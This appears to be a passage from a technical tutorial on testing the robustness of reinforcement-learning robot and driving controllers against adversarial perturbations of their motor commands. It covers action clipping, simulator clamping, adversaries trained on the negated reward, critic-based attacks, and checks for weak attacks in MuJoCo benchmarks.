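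Optimal control theory gives a reason. If the motion depends linearly on the command at each moment and the reward depends only on the state, the long-run value is a linear function of the command, so it is highest at one end of the range unless the function is flat. A penalty proportional to the command's size adds zero as a third possible optimum, while a penalty proportional to its square generally makes intermediate commands optimal.

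Most of the tasks in the study had no penalty on commands, whereas Gymnasium's walking tasks penalize squared torques. That penalty can be too small to prevent saturation. If a small increase in a torque adds *g* per unit to the future return, and the penalty is *w* times the torque squared, the best torque is *g*/(2*w*), clipped to the bounds of ±1. The motor therefore saturates once *g* reaches 2*w*. In Walker2d *w* is 0.001, so a gain of 0.002 points per unit of torque is enough, and a good policy scores about 4 points a step. In HalfCheetah *w* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.2. By this rough calculation, saturation should be common in Walker2d and less common in HalfCheetah, but the only way to know for a given victim is to record its commands.

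Against a purely bang-bang victim, an action attack with ε below 1 can only weaken chosen motors at chosen moments. The reachable interval for each motor is half as wide as in the middle of the range, but this does not halve the harm. A policy often saturates a motor because it needs all the available torque, and an inward push reduces that torque. In the one-motor system, ε = 0.2 causes only small errors near the target, but it removes a fifth of the region from which the controller can recover. The loss of return can also rise more steeply with ε at a bound than in the middle of the range.

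The bounds are limits of the motor itself, so they give real protection against outward pushes, unlike a raw output of 3. Clipping also means that two victims tested at the same ε may face perturbations of different sizes, so a report should include the share of commands that were saturated.

Seyde and colleagues also tested robustness, exposing both kinds of policy to delayed, noisy, stuck and missing sensor signals and to a lower control frequency, but not to an adversary. The two kinds performed similarly. They suggest that the robot's mechanics smooth out the abrupt switching. That smoothing does not protect against an adversary that weakens the same motor for fifty steps in a row. Penalising large commands during training reduced the bang-bang behaviour but made the gaits only slightly more robust to the disturbances they tested.

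### Clamping and control costs in simulators

Even correct attack code can give a wrong result if the simulator and the reward use different versions of the action. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the walking tasks, can clip commands itself, which its developers call clamping. When this setting is on, MuJoCo clamps a motor's input to its control range at runtime, according to a comment in *MjActuator.cs*, a MuJoCo source file that the Linux distribution Debian republishes. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, specifying a range switches the setting on by default, but a global flag named "clampctrl" can disable clamping for all motors. With clamping off, a command of 1.2 produces more than the nominal maximum torque, and saturation no longer blocks outward pushes.

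The reward may be calculated from the unclamped action. A blog post, *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), reproduces older code from Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. In that code, the step function passes the action to the simulator and then calculates the control cost from the same variable without clipping it. If MuJoCo internally clamps a command of 1.2 to 1, the motor delivers 1 but the victim's control cost is based on 1.2. The Farama Foundation's description of HalfCheetah defines the cost as 0.1 times the squared length of the action but doesn't specify whether the action is clamped first.

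An adversary could exploit this gap to lower the return without affecting the robot's motion. If all six of HalfCheetah's motors are saturated and the adversary pushes each action 0.2 past its limit, the penalty for large actions rises from 0.6 to 0.864 points a step, or by 264 points over 1,000 steps. The ordinary policies that Nie and colleagues trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for deterministic policies, had an average nominal return of 9,745, so they would lose under 3 percent. The policies they trained with Tessler and colleagues' methods averaged 1,461 and would lose 18 percent. These losses are upper limits, because no victim saturates every motor at every step. In Walker2d, the same attack would lower the return by less than 3 points an episode.

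A short test shows how the installed version handles out-of-range actions. The tester starts twice from the same state, sending 1 to all six HalfCheetah motors the first time and 1.2 the second. If the next states match, something clamps the commands. The environment also returns the individual reward terms, so the tester can see whether the control cost stays at 0.6 or rises to 0.864.

Clipping the perturbed action before it enters the environment removes the discrepancy, because the physics and the reward then use the same action. The attack can still legitimately reduce the control cost. Weakening six saturated motors from 1 to 0.8 reduces HalfCheetah's control cost by 0.216 points a step, so the adversary has to reduce the forward reward by more than that to lower the return. To separate this effect from the damage to the gait, the tester can repeat the attack with the control cost set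 to zero. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* uses this setting in a humanoid example. If the victim, adversary and random seeds stay the same, the motion does not change, and only the control cost is removed from the reward.

Some simulators have limits that change as the machine moves. Newton, another physics simulator, optionally delays a command, uses a control law to calculate the motor's effort, and then clamps that effort to a limit that may depend on the joint's speed or position. When the limit varies, the adversary's reachable interval changes from step to step.

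When the policy commands joint angles instead of torques, the controller's torque limit can cancel the effect of an attack even if the angle command is well inside its range. Suppose that a controller applies 50 newton-metres per radian of error, up to a maximum of 20 newton-metres. An error of 0.5 radians would require 25 newton-metres, so the motor delivers 20. If the attack moves the target 0.05 radians closer, the required torque falls to 22.5, but the motor still delivers 20 and the motion doesn't change. If the simulated controller matches the one on the real machine, the real machine is also robust to this perturbation.

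### Flat gradients and wasted pushes

Many attacks search for a damaging shift by following a gradient, the rate at which the outcome changes as the shift changes. If the gradient passes through the clipping function, it becomes zero as soon as the perturbed command leaves the range. Suppose the intended action is 1 and the search starts from a random shift of +0.1. A slightly larger or smaller shift changes nothing, so the search stays there and ends with a harmless shift, although a shift of −0.2 might have made the robot fall. If the raw output is 3 and isn't clipped before the shift is added, the gradient is zero for every permitted shift.

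An adversary trained by trial and error has a similar difficulty. All outward pushes on a saturated motor have the same result, so the adversary cannot learn which way to push by comparing their rewards. It has to try an inward push by chance before it can learn this.

Leaving the clip out of the search causes a different error. Nie and colleagues' gradient search takes 15 to 20 small steps and limits the shift to between −ε and ε after each one, but their formula does not limit the sum of action and shift. Starting from a command of 1, such a search can use the critic to evaluate a command of 1.2. A critic trained only on commands inside the range may wrongly give 1.2 a low value. If it does, the attack chooses an outward push, which the simulator discards.

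The attacker can fix this by taking the gradient with respect to the executed action and, after each step, moving that action back into the reachable interval if it has left it. Alternatively, the attacker can rescale the adversary's output to the reachable interval, so that −1 always means its lower end and +1 its upper end. Different outputs then always produce different actions, but an output of 0 can now change the policy's action. With a = 0.95 and ε = 0.2, it would produce the interval's midpoint, 0.875.

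The requested shift is therefore a poor measure of how much the adversary changed the victim's actions. Suppose an adversary always requests the full 0.2, 70 percent of the victim's commands are saturated, and half of the pushes on those commands are outward. The requested shift averages 0.2 in size, but the realised shift (the executed action minus the intended action) averages at most 0.13. If the return barely drops, a reader who sees only the requested shifts may conclude that the victim is robust, when clipping may have removed at least a third of the requested shift.

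Control values read back from the simulator may not show whether a command was clipped. According to Debian's *changelog.rst*, a copy of MuJoCo's change history, the engine no longer clamps its stored control values in place. Logging those values after a step therefore gives the command that the code sent, even if the motor received a clipped version.

### Recommended order and log

For a test of errors in the executed command, each step should run in this order:

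1. The victim produces its raw output, including any random draw and any tanh.
2. The code converts the output to the machine's units and clips it to the permitted range. The result is the intended action.
3. The adversary chooses its shift, and the code limits the shift to ε times half the range.
4. The code adds the shift and clips the sum. The result is the executed action.
5. The environment receives the executed action and uses it for both the physics and the control cost.

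In Gymnasium, programmers often implement clipping and perturbation as wrappers around the environment, and the outermost wrapper handles the action first. The wrapper that clips the victim's output must therefore go outside the one that adds the perturbation, and a second clipping wrapper must go inside both.

The log should contain the following quantities for every motor and step, apart from the reward terms, which need only one entry per step:

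| Quantity | Problem that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Raw output | Overshoot, which would hide the attack if the first clip were missing |
| Intended action | How often the victim saturates its motors without the adversary's help |
| Requested shift | An adversary that has stopped using its full allowance |
| Executed action | Commands outside the range, which point to a missing final clip |
| Realised shift | Pushes lost at the bounds |
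| Separate reward terms | A loss of return that comes from the control cost and not from the motion |

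## Training an adversary on the negated reward

A trained victim follows a fixed rule, so an adversary can treat it as part of the simulated environment and learn by trial and error which changes to the victim's actions do the most damage. The adversary needs only a reward, not the victim's weights or the equations of motion. The simplest choice is the negative of the victim's reward.

Unlike an attack that treats each step in isolation, a trained adversary can account for the later effects of a perturbation. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the first attacks on learned policies as aiming for large damage at the current time, while later ones tried to maximise the total damage. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along a trajectory. For example, a shift that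 does not lower a walking robot's reward at first can put its foot in the wrong place, so that a second shift half a second later makes it fall.

### The adversary's decision process

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) sets out the argument for two simulated opponents. If one of them no longer learns, the two-player game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the other, with the first player's policy built into the transitions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) applies the same reasoning to observation attacks, in which the adversary's action is a false observation. Nie and colleagues do so for action attacks. With clipping added, the two processes compare as follows:

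| | Victim's process | Adversary's process |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | s |
| Action | Motor command a | Shift δ |
| Reward | r | −r |
| Transition | The simulator executes a | The victim outputs a, the code adds the shift and clips the sum, and the simulator executes the result |

Let u = clip(a + ε · h · δ) be the executed action, with h for half the motor's range. Let L(s) be the lowest expected discounted return to which any permitted adversary can hold the victim from state s. Then

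L(s) = min over δ of E[r(s, u) + γ · L(s′)]

This is the adversary's Bellman equation, where E averages over any randomness in the victim's action and the next state. The adversary's value is −L(s), and its best response in each state is a δ that attains the minimum.

The equation has exactly one solution, and repeatedly substituting any starting guess for L into the right-hand side converges to it. If two guesses differ by at most D in any state, the results of substituting them differ by at most γD, because neither averaging nor minimising can increase the difference. With γ = 0.99, each substitution reduces the largest difference by at least 1 percent, so at most a hundredth of it remains after about 460 substitutions.

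The adversary's best response can be a stationary deterministic rule, which always applies the same shift δ in the same state. Memory doesn't help, because the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and δ. Randomness doesn't help either, because choosing at random between two shifts gives the victim an average of their returns, which cannot be lower than the smaller of the two.

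An adversary with a stationary policy can achieve the lowest return if rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, the adversary observes the full state, and the victim's policy is fixed and doesn't depend on the past. A best shift δ must also exist, which it does if the outcome varies continuously with δ. Foot contacts can break that continuity, but a stationary policy can generally still get arbitrarily close to the lowest return.

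Some victims have a memory. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used policies with an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one step to the next. The adversary's state must then include the contents of that layer. Strictly, it must also include the time remaining if episodes have a fixed length.

### An environment wrapper

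In code, the adversary's process is a wrapper around the original environment. Any standard algorithm can train in it without knowing that a victim is inside:

```
setup(env, victim, normaliser, eps):
    stop all learning in the victim
    stop all updates of the normaliser
    half = (high - low) / 2
    adversary's action space = [-1, 1] for each motor

reset():
    s = env.reset()
    a = clip(victim(normaliser(s)), low, high)
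    return (s, a)

step(delta):
    delta = clip(delta, -1, 1)
    u = clip(a + eps * half * delta, low, high)
    s, r, terminated, truncated = env.step(u)
    a = clip(victim(normaliser(s)), low, high)
    return (s, a), -r, terminated, truncated

train:
    for each random seed:
        start a new PPO or SAC adversary
        train it in the wrapped environment
        test it at intervals and keep the strongest version
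    test the strongest version on new episodes
```

Many training programs rescale each observation by a running mean and standard deviation, and the victim's network works properly only with those statistics. This normaliser is easy to overlook. If the code leaves it out, the victim may fall over even without an attack, and the attack will look very effective. If the normaliser keeps updating, the unusual states that the adversary causes will gradually change how the victim's observations are rescaled. The victim is then no longer fixed, and part of the damage comes from distorted observations.

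The wrapper also has to distinguish termination from truncation. An episode is terminated when the robot falls, after which no further reward follows, and truncated when time runs out although the robot could have kept walking. At a time limit, the learning algorithm should still add the estimated value of the next state. If it uses zero there, as it does after a fall, it trains the adversary as if reaching the time limit were as good as causing a fall.

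PPO learns from recent episodes and then discards them, while SAC keeps old transitions and reuses them. Reuse works well here because the victim is frozen, so the adversary's environment doesn't change. SAC also rewards its policy for acting randomly, which helps the adversary explore. The best response needs no randomness, so the tester should use the mean of the policy's output in the final test. Both algorithms need many samples. Nie and colleagues warn that learning an adversary can take more samples than learning the original task, and they developed a critic-based alternative partly for that reason.

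### One transition in numbers

Suppose that Walker2d is moving at about 3 metres per second, ε is 0.2 and the adversary chooses the following shifts:

| Joint | Intended | δ | Sum | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right hip | 0.95 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Right knee | −0.40 | −1 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Right ankle | 0.10 | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Left hip | −1.00 | 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Left knee | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
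| Left ankle | 0.60 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The squares of the executed torques add up to 2.25, so the torque penalty is 0.00225. If the robot's speed over the step is 2.9 metres per second, the victim's reward is 1 + 2.9 − 0.00225 = 3.898 and the adversary's is −3.898. The learning algorithm stores the old state, δ, −3.898 and the new state.

A reward of −3.898 can still be a good result for the adversary, because its shift only has to beat the alternatives. Suppose the adversary's critic values the new state at −310, which means it predicts that the victim will collect another 310 discounted points. The step is then worth −3.898 + 0.99 · (−310) = −310.8. Without the shift, the robot would have moved at 3.0 metres per second and reached a state worth −330, for a total of −330.7. The shift therefore gained the adversary 19.9 points, of which only 0.1 came from the lost speed and the rest from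 the robot's worse position.

### What the adversary observes

The wrapper above gives the adversary both the state and the intended action. If the victim is deterministic, the action adds no information beyond the state, but including it means the adversary's network doesn't have to learn to imitate the victim.

If the victim samples its actions, the adversary's timing matters. Writing δ for the shift itself, as Nie and colleagues do, and Q for the return that follows under the worst future attack, the two possibilities are:

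- δ chosen before the draw: min over δ of E[Q(s, a + δ)]
- δ chosen after the draw: E[min over δ of Q(s, a + δ)]

An adversary that sees the sampled action before choosing its perturbation can lower the policy's expected reward at least as much as one that chooses first. For example, a vehicle might avoid an obstacle by steering at 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, with a reward equal to the absolute value of the executed command. With ε = 0.2, an adversary that chooses first cannot lower the average reward. A shift of 0.2 produces commands of 0.7 or −0.3, so the average stays at 0.5. An adversary that sees the sampled action can always shift the command towards zero, and so towards the obstacle, which lowers the reward to 0.3.

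Nie and colleagues use two versions of the adversary. The operator in their convergence proof minimises over δ outside the average, so it describes an adversary that chooses δ before the policy samples an action. The perturbation they compute in practice minimises Q for a particular action, after sampling. The two are equivalent for their deterministic TD3 victims, but for a PPO victim that samples its actions, the proof covers a weaker attack than the one they define. This is easily fixed by moving the minimum inside the average, which leaves the contraction argument intact. The adversary's state then becomes the pair (s, a).

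The choice should depend on the threat. An intruder on the command channel can read each command before altering it, whereas a motor error that does not depend on the victim's latest random draw fits the first version better. Many testers avoid the choice by switching off the victim's random draws. They should then also switch them off while training the adversary, or it will learn to attack a different victim from the one in the test.

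### What the negated reward encourages

With a reward of 1 point per step for staying upright and γ = 0.99, the victim's discounted future reward is at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points. The adversary receives the negative of this reward, so it avoids a loss of up to 100 points by ending the episode immediately. In Walker2d the victim also receives about 3 points per step for its speed, which raises the avoidable loss to as much as about 400 points.

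Permanently slowing the robot from 3 to 2 metres per second earns the adversary 100 points. Because later rewards are discounted, causing a fall earns no more than that if it takes 138 steps, or 1.1 seconds. An adversary that has not yet found a quick way to trip the robot may therefore learn to slow it down instead.

When every reward is negative, the adversary instead benefits from prolonging the episode. Suppose a robot arm loses 1 point per step until it touches a target, which ends the episode. The adversary gains up to 100 points by keeping the arm away from the target for as long as possible, which is probably what the tester intended. But if hitting the table also ends the episode, the adversary will steer the arm clear of the table unless the collision penalty exceeds the points the arm would otherwise lose in the remaining steps. If the adversary could otherwise delay the arm forever,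 the penalty would have to exceed 100 points.

The discount can change which failure the adversary prefers. In Lunar Lander, leaving aside the other reward terms, the penalty is 100 points for a crash and 300 for firing the main engine for 1,000 frames, so an undiscounted adversary would keep the craft hovering. With γ = 0.99, the firing penalty adds up to at most 30 points, and the adversary would crash the craft immediately instead.

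The adversary's reward should not be made positive by adding a constant, because the adversary may then learn to keep the robot upright. Suppose the adversary receives 5 − r at each step, where r is the walker's reward, and a fall ends the episode. If the walker earns 4 points a step, the adversary receives 1 point for every step of undisturbed walking and nothing after a fall. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is harmless, but adding a constant is harmless only if the adversary cannot affect the length of the episode.

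### Attacks with a different objective

An adversary can lower a policy's return without causing harm. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driving policy's reward usually includes efficiency and comfort, so a zero-sum adversary may learn to make the ride slow or unpleasant instead of causing a crash.

In the paper's own reward function, the car receives its speed divided by the maximum of 15 metres per second at each step, and it loses 1 point for a collision. Slowing the car from 13 to 10 metres per second reduces its reward by 0.2 points a step, so five slow steps lose it as much as the collision penalty. How strongly this discourages the adversary from causing crashes depends on whether a collision ends the episode. If it does, a crash also deprives the car of all the speed reward it would have earned afterwards.

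Fan and colleagues instead gave their adversary 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise. This makes the game general-sum, since the two players' rewards need not add up to zero. They trained the adversary with SAC to disturb the car's observations during an unprotected left turn in a traffic simulator. At the largest disturbance they tried, an ordinary PPO policy went from no collisions to colliding in 99 percent of episodes. Its average speed rose slightly, from 13.05 to 13.67 metres per second, so the car would have seemed to be driving better if judged by the speed term alone. Their main comparison uses only this adversary, so it does not measure how a zero-sum one would have performed.

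The same objective works for an action attack, and only the reward line of the wrapper has to change. But the adversary gets no reward signal until it causes a collision, which may never happen during training if ε is small. A tester could train on −r first and then switch to the collision reward. The resulting drop in return is still a lower bound on the worst possible drop, though probably a loose one, because the collision reward trains the adversary to cause collisions rather than to lower the return.

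An attacker may also want to steer a robot to a particular goal. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to do this in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They assume the attacker can read and alter the commands and has a working copy of the victim and its environment, or a substitute for them. The attacker does not need the victim's weights.

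In the two tasks, Point-Goal and Car-Goal, a small robot must drive to a randomly placed goal. The Point robot moves and turns directly, while the Car robot has two independently driven wheels. The adversary's reward at each step is the distance by which the robot has moved closer to the attacker's goal, plus 1 if it reaches that goal and minus 1 if it is at its own. Lee and colleagues trained five victims for each task with PPO for 5 million steps, then trained the adversaries for just as long.

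They compared two kinds of adversary. One observed the victim's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, while the other also observed everything the victim did. The table gives the average number of goals reached per 1,000-step episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart:

| Task | Adversary's observations | Attacker's goals | Victim's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Commands and distance | 11.1 | 0.8 |
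| Point-Goal | The same, plus the victim's observations | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Car-Goal | Commands and distance | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Car-Goal | The same, plus the victim's observations | 1.5 | 3.6 |

In Point-Goal, the better-performing adversary took almost complete control of the robot. Car-Goal was harder, and the results varied widely between victims. The objective does not limit the size of the shift, so the experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not how well a robot can withstand one at a given ε.

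### Signs of an under-trained adversary

The most serious failure in this kind of test is a poorly trained adversary, because the final score alone does not show whether the victim is strong or the attack is weak. Some weak attacks can still be detected. Certain changes cannot make the best possible attack less effective, so if the trained attack becomes less effective after one of them, the adversary has not learned the best attack available.

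Extra information cannot weaken an adversary's best response, since the adversary can ignore it. Yet in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the adversaries with more information did worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain enough information and that the additional observations acted as noise during training. If so, the better-informed adversaries were far from their best response. The training curves support this. In Point-Goal, only two of the five better-informed adversaries reached high rewards, compared with four of the five others. In Car-Goal, one of the better-informed adversaries did, compared with two of the others.

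In 15 more pairs of victim and adversary trained on Car-Goal, adversaries earned less against victims that often commanded the extremes of the action range. The same doubt applies to this result, because clipping both protects such victims and makes learning harder for the adversary, and either effect, or both, could explain the correlation.

Loosening a constraint is another change that cannot weaken the best response. Liang and colleagues study disturbances that, like wind, do not reverse direction from one moment to the next. Their temporally coupled adversary must keep each shift within ε and also satisfy

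‖shift at step t+1 − shift at step t‖ ≤ ε̄

Here ε̄ is a second limit, which they usually set to ε/5. Going from a full shift in one direction to a full shift in the opposite direction then takes at least ten steps. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the condition has no effect, because two shifts of size at most ε never differ by more than 2ε. The adversary's state must include its previous shift, since the condition depends on it.

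The coupled adversary must satisfy both limits and the unrestricted adversary only the first, so the unrestricted adversary could copy anything the coupled one does. If the coupled adversary lowers the victim's return further, by more than chance can explain, the unrestricted adversary was not a best response.

Liang and colleagues saw this pattern when they attacked the observations of a policy trained with WocaR-PPO, a defence against observation attacks, and varied ε̄. The attack worked well at ε̄ = 0.02, but the victim's return rose as they loosened the limit. Their explanation is that a narrower range of choices helps the adversary find a good attack. That is plausible, and it makes coupling useful for training, but it also means that the returns under the looser limits were too high to represent the worst case. The same reasoning applies to action attacks.

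Any shift allowed at ε = 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.2, so a larger ε should never leave the victim with a higher return. If it does, the tester can start training the adversary for ε = 0.2 from the one trained at 0.1, halving its outputs to keep the actual shifts the same. The new adversary then starts out as strong as the one trained at 0.1.

### Checks before reporting a result

The first step is to test the code. With δ fixed at zero, the wrapped environment must reproduce the nominal return. The adversary should also solve a problem with a known answer. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) uses one such problem, a two-state decision process small enough that the effect of every permitted change to the victim's policy can be calculated. Three rule-based attacks missed the most harmful change, but the paper's learned attack found it.

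The one-motor system x′ = 1.2x + u from the previous section can serve the same purpose for action attacks. Let the victim command −1.2x, clipped to between −1 and 1, and let its reward be −|x|. With ε = 0.2, the best adversary always pushes x away from 0. Starting from x = 4.5, it should drive x past 5, where the victim cannot recover. Starting from x = 3.5, the victim should still bring x back to 0.2 despite the attack. An adversary that cannot reproduce these results is unlikely to do well on a walking robot.

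For the real test, the following checks catch most weak adversaries:

1. Train several adversaries from different random seeds. If only two runs in five succeed, as in Point-Goal, a single run has a 60 percent chance of failing. The chance that five independent runs all fail is about 8 percent, and for ten runs it is below 1 percent.
2. Use at least two algorithms, such as PPO and SAC. They explore differently, so they are less likely to miss the same attack.
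3. Double the training time for the strongest run. If the victim's return keeps falling, training stopped too early.
4. Train against each victim separately. Liang and colleagues trained new adversaries from scratch for every policy they tested. An adversary trained on one victim may do little to another, which would make the second look robust.
5. Compare the result with cheap attacks, including random shifts, constant pushes and attacks that use a critic. In Walker2d there are only 64 ways to push all six motors constantly at full strength, so a tester can try them all.

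Beating random noise is a very low standard for a trained adversary. In Nie and colleagues' tests on Walker2d, uniformly random shifts reduced an ordinary PPO policy's average return from 4,324 to 4,283, and random shifts of maximum size reduced it to 3,992. Their strongest critic-based attack reduced it to 1,319. A trained adversary that reduced the return to 3,000 would beat both kinds of noise but do less than half the damage of the critic-based attack.

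If a low-compute attack or a more tightly constrained adversary does the most damage, the tester should report its result for the given ε. The tester should choose the attack on one set of episodes and measure the return on another, since the lowest of many noisy averages is partly due to chance.

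## Computing perturbations from gradients, critics and planning

Several attacks compute each shift directly, without training an adversary policy. They draw it at random, search over simulated episodes or follow the gradient of a critic. In the formulas below, commands run from −1 to 1, the victim's command *a* is already clipped to that range, and δ is the shift, limited to ε per motor.

### Random noise and random corners

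The weakest attack draws each motor's shift uniformly between −ε and ε. It needs write access to the commands and almost no computation. Researchers can use it to estimate the harm from actuator errors that vary independently from step to step.

The second baseline shifts each motor's action by either −ε or ε at random, which amounts to picking a random corner of the box of permitted shifts. A uniform shift has an average size of ε/2 and a mean square of ε²/3, so corner shifts are twice as large on average and have three times the mean square, within the same bound. Neither baseline uses the state, so successive shifts still largely cancel out.

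A random push held constant for a whole episode doesn't cancel itself out over time. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, multiplied each torque by 1 + δᵢ, drawing δᵢ once per episode from −0.3 to 0.3 for Hopper. An ordinary PPO policy's average return over 1,000 episodes fell from 2,529 to 1,456. In tests by Nie and colleagues, additive noise of up to 0.2, redrawn at each step, lowered a PPO hopper's return only from 3,180 to 2,916. The constant perturbation lowered the return more, as expected, but the policies, limits and formulas differ, so constancy may not explain the whole gap.

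### Searching for one fixed perturbation

A tester who has a simulator but no critic can search for the worst constant perturbation. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, did this with differential evolution, using the same multiplicative formula. The method keeps a population of candidate perturbations (120 for Ant) and scores each by the victim's average return over 100 simulated walks. It creates new candidates from old ones:

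v = δ_best + F · (δ₁ − δ₂)

Here δ_best is the most damaging perturbation found so far, δ₁ and δ₂ are two random members of the population, and F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The method then mixes the coordinates of *v* with those of an existing candidate, clips the result to the ε-box, and replaces the old candidate if the new one does at least as much damage. As the candidates become more alike, the search takes smaller steps.

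All the computation happens before the attack. One generation of 120 candidates requires 12,000 walks to evaluate, and Otomo and colleagues allowed the search almost 21 hours on Ant. The result is a list of eight numbers for the attacker to apply. Given the same time, random search and numerical gradient descent found weaker perturbations.

Ayabe and colleagues used this search on PPO, SAC and TD3 policies for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. In all nine combinations, the searched perturbation lowered the return more than random perturbations did. For TD3 on Ant, with δᵢ up to 0.5, the return was 5,154 without an attack, 3,349 under random perturbations and 685 under the searched one.

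Otomo and colleagues found no change in the humanoid's return at any attack strength up to 0.5 and concluded that it was robust, perhaps because it had fallen so often in training. A simpler explanation is that the policy's raw outputs exceed the torque limit. If the raw output is 1 and the attack halves it to 0.5, the simulator clips both values to the limit of 0.4. Otomo and colleagues clip the perturbation but describe no clipping of the policy's output before the attack. Even without this problem, the result would cover only constant scaling of the torques.

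### Descending a critic

A critic makes it possible to choose a different shift in every state. The attack that Nie and colleagues call Min-Q selects

δ = argmin Q(s, a + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

TD3 and SAC victims already include a suitable critic. PPO usually learns only the value of each state, so the tester must train a Q-function on the victim's behaviour. Nie and colleagues trained a separate critic for every victim. The attack needs the state, the intended action and the critic, but not the victim's weights.

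Projected gradient descent finds an approximate minimum. It starts from the intended action, u = a, and repeats the following update for every motor:

uᵢ ← clip(uᵢ − η · sign(∂Q/∂uᵢ), max(−1, aᵢ − ε), min(1, aᵢ + ε))

The step of size η lowers the critic's estimate, and the clip then projects *u* back to the nearest permitted action. Each motor can be clipped separately because the ε-box and the action range are both boxes, so their intersection is also a box. With an ℓ2 limit, shrinking the shift to the permitted length and then clipping gives a permitted action, but not always the nearest one.

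Suppose the victim intends (0.95, 0.30), ε is 0.2 and the critic's gradient is (−50, 80). The search raises the first command and lowers the second until it reaches (1.00, 0.10). If the gradient stays constant, the predicted loss is 50 · 0.05 + 80 · 0.2 = 18.5 points.

During robust training, Nie and colleagues use a step size of ε/K, where K is the number of steps. K steps of this size reach just far enough to get from the centre of the box to its edge, but not from one edge to the opposite one. Using steps of 2ε/K and several random starting points makes the search less likely to miss a better shift. The update in their appendix also has a plus sign before the gradient, so copying it as written would raise the critic's value instead of lowering it.

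On small robots, the tester can check the search by evaluating the critic at every corner of the permitted box. The box has 8 corners for Hopper, 64 for Walker2d and 256 for Ant, but 131,072 for Humanoid. If a corner has a lower value than the action the search found, the search stopped too early.

### Why the ordinary critic misleads

Q(s, u) estimates the return if the machine executes *u* now and the victim then continues undisturbed. Min-Q therefore looks for the single perturbation that most reduces the return, even though the attack will continue at the next step.

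A small example shows how much this can matter. A robot earns 4 points per step while walking, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99 its return is 400. At each step of normal walking, the adversary can either slow the robot, which reduces its reward by 1 point, or tilt it, which doesn't reduce its reward immediately. A tilted robot earns 3.5 points on the next step and then recovers if left alone, but a push during that step makes it fall and ends the episode.

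| Adversary's choice | Value if the attack then stops | Value if the best attack follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the robot | 3 + 0.99 · 400 = 399.0 | 3 + 0.99 · 7.5 = 10.4 |
| Tilt the robot | 4 + 0.99 · 399.5 = 399.5 | 4 + 0.99 · 3.5 = 7.5 |

The ordinary critic rates slowing the robot as slightly more harmful than tilting it, so the attack slows the robot at every step, and the robot still gets a return of 300. Tilting the robot and then pushing it would leave a return of only 7.5. The critic correctly estimates the harm of the fatal push once the robot is tilted. But its estimate for the tilt assumes that the attack won't interfere afterward, so it leaves out the harm a later push would do.

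The critic can also be wrong about the current step. It learns mainly from actions close to the victim's own, and a shifted action may lie outside its training data. A search for the lowest estimate tends to find actions whose value the critic underestimates, and those may be harmless.

### A critic for a continuing attack

Nie and colleagues solve the first problem by changing what the critic learns. Their worst-case Bellman operator replaces an estimate Q with

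(TQ)(s, u) = r(s, u) + γ · E[min over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of E[Q(s′, a′ + δ)]]

The outer average is over the next state s′ and the inner one is over the victim's next action a′. Because the rule is recursive, the minimum assumes that the adversary will choose the most damaging attack at every later step. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) had already defined a similar worst-attack value for observation attacks, and Nie and colleagues note that their convergence proof resembles the one in that paper.

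Minimising and averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two estimates, and the discount reduces it, so the operator is a contraction. The adversary's own Bellman equation has only one solution for the same reason. Applying the operator repeatedly to any starting estimate converges to the return from executing *u* now and facing the best possible adversary from then on.

This guarantee applies to exact calculations, not to a neural network fitted to samples. A gradient search that misses the true minimum also makes the learned values too high, so the critic underestimates the damage later attacks could do.

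To train the critic for an attack, Nie and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run the victim with random noise on its actions and store what happens.
2. At each further step, they execute the shift that minimises the current critic and store the result.
3. For a batch of stored steps, they compute the victim's action in the next state and search for the most harmful shift there.
4. They move the critic's estimate towards the reward plus γ times the value under that shift.

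The second step matters because the critic has to be accurate in the states the attack leads to. The procedure is close to training an adversary by Q-learning, with a gradient search in place of the adversary's network. It still needs many interactions with the environment, and the tester has to repeat it for every victim and every ε. Nie and colleagues call this attack Min-OA-Q, where OA stands for "optimal adversary", and use 30 gradient steps for each control step.

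### Results on undefended policies

The table gives average returns for ordinary PPO and TD3 policies under the four attacks.

| Victim | Nominal | Uniform noise | Random corners | Ordinary critic | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
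| TD3, Ant | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| TD3, Hopper | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

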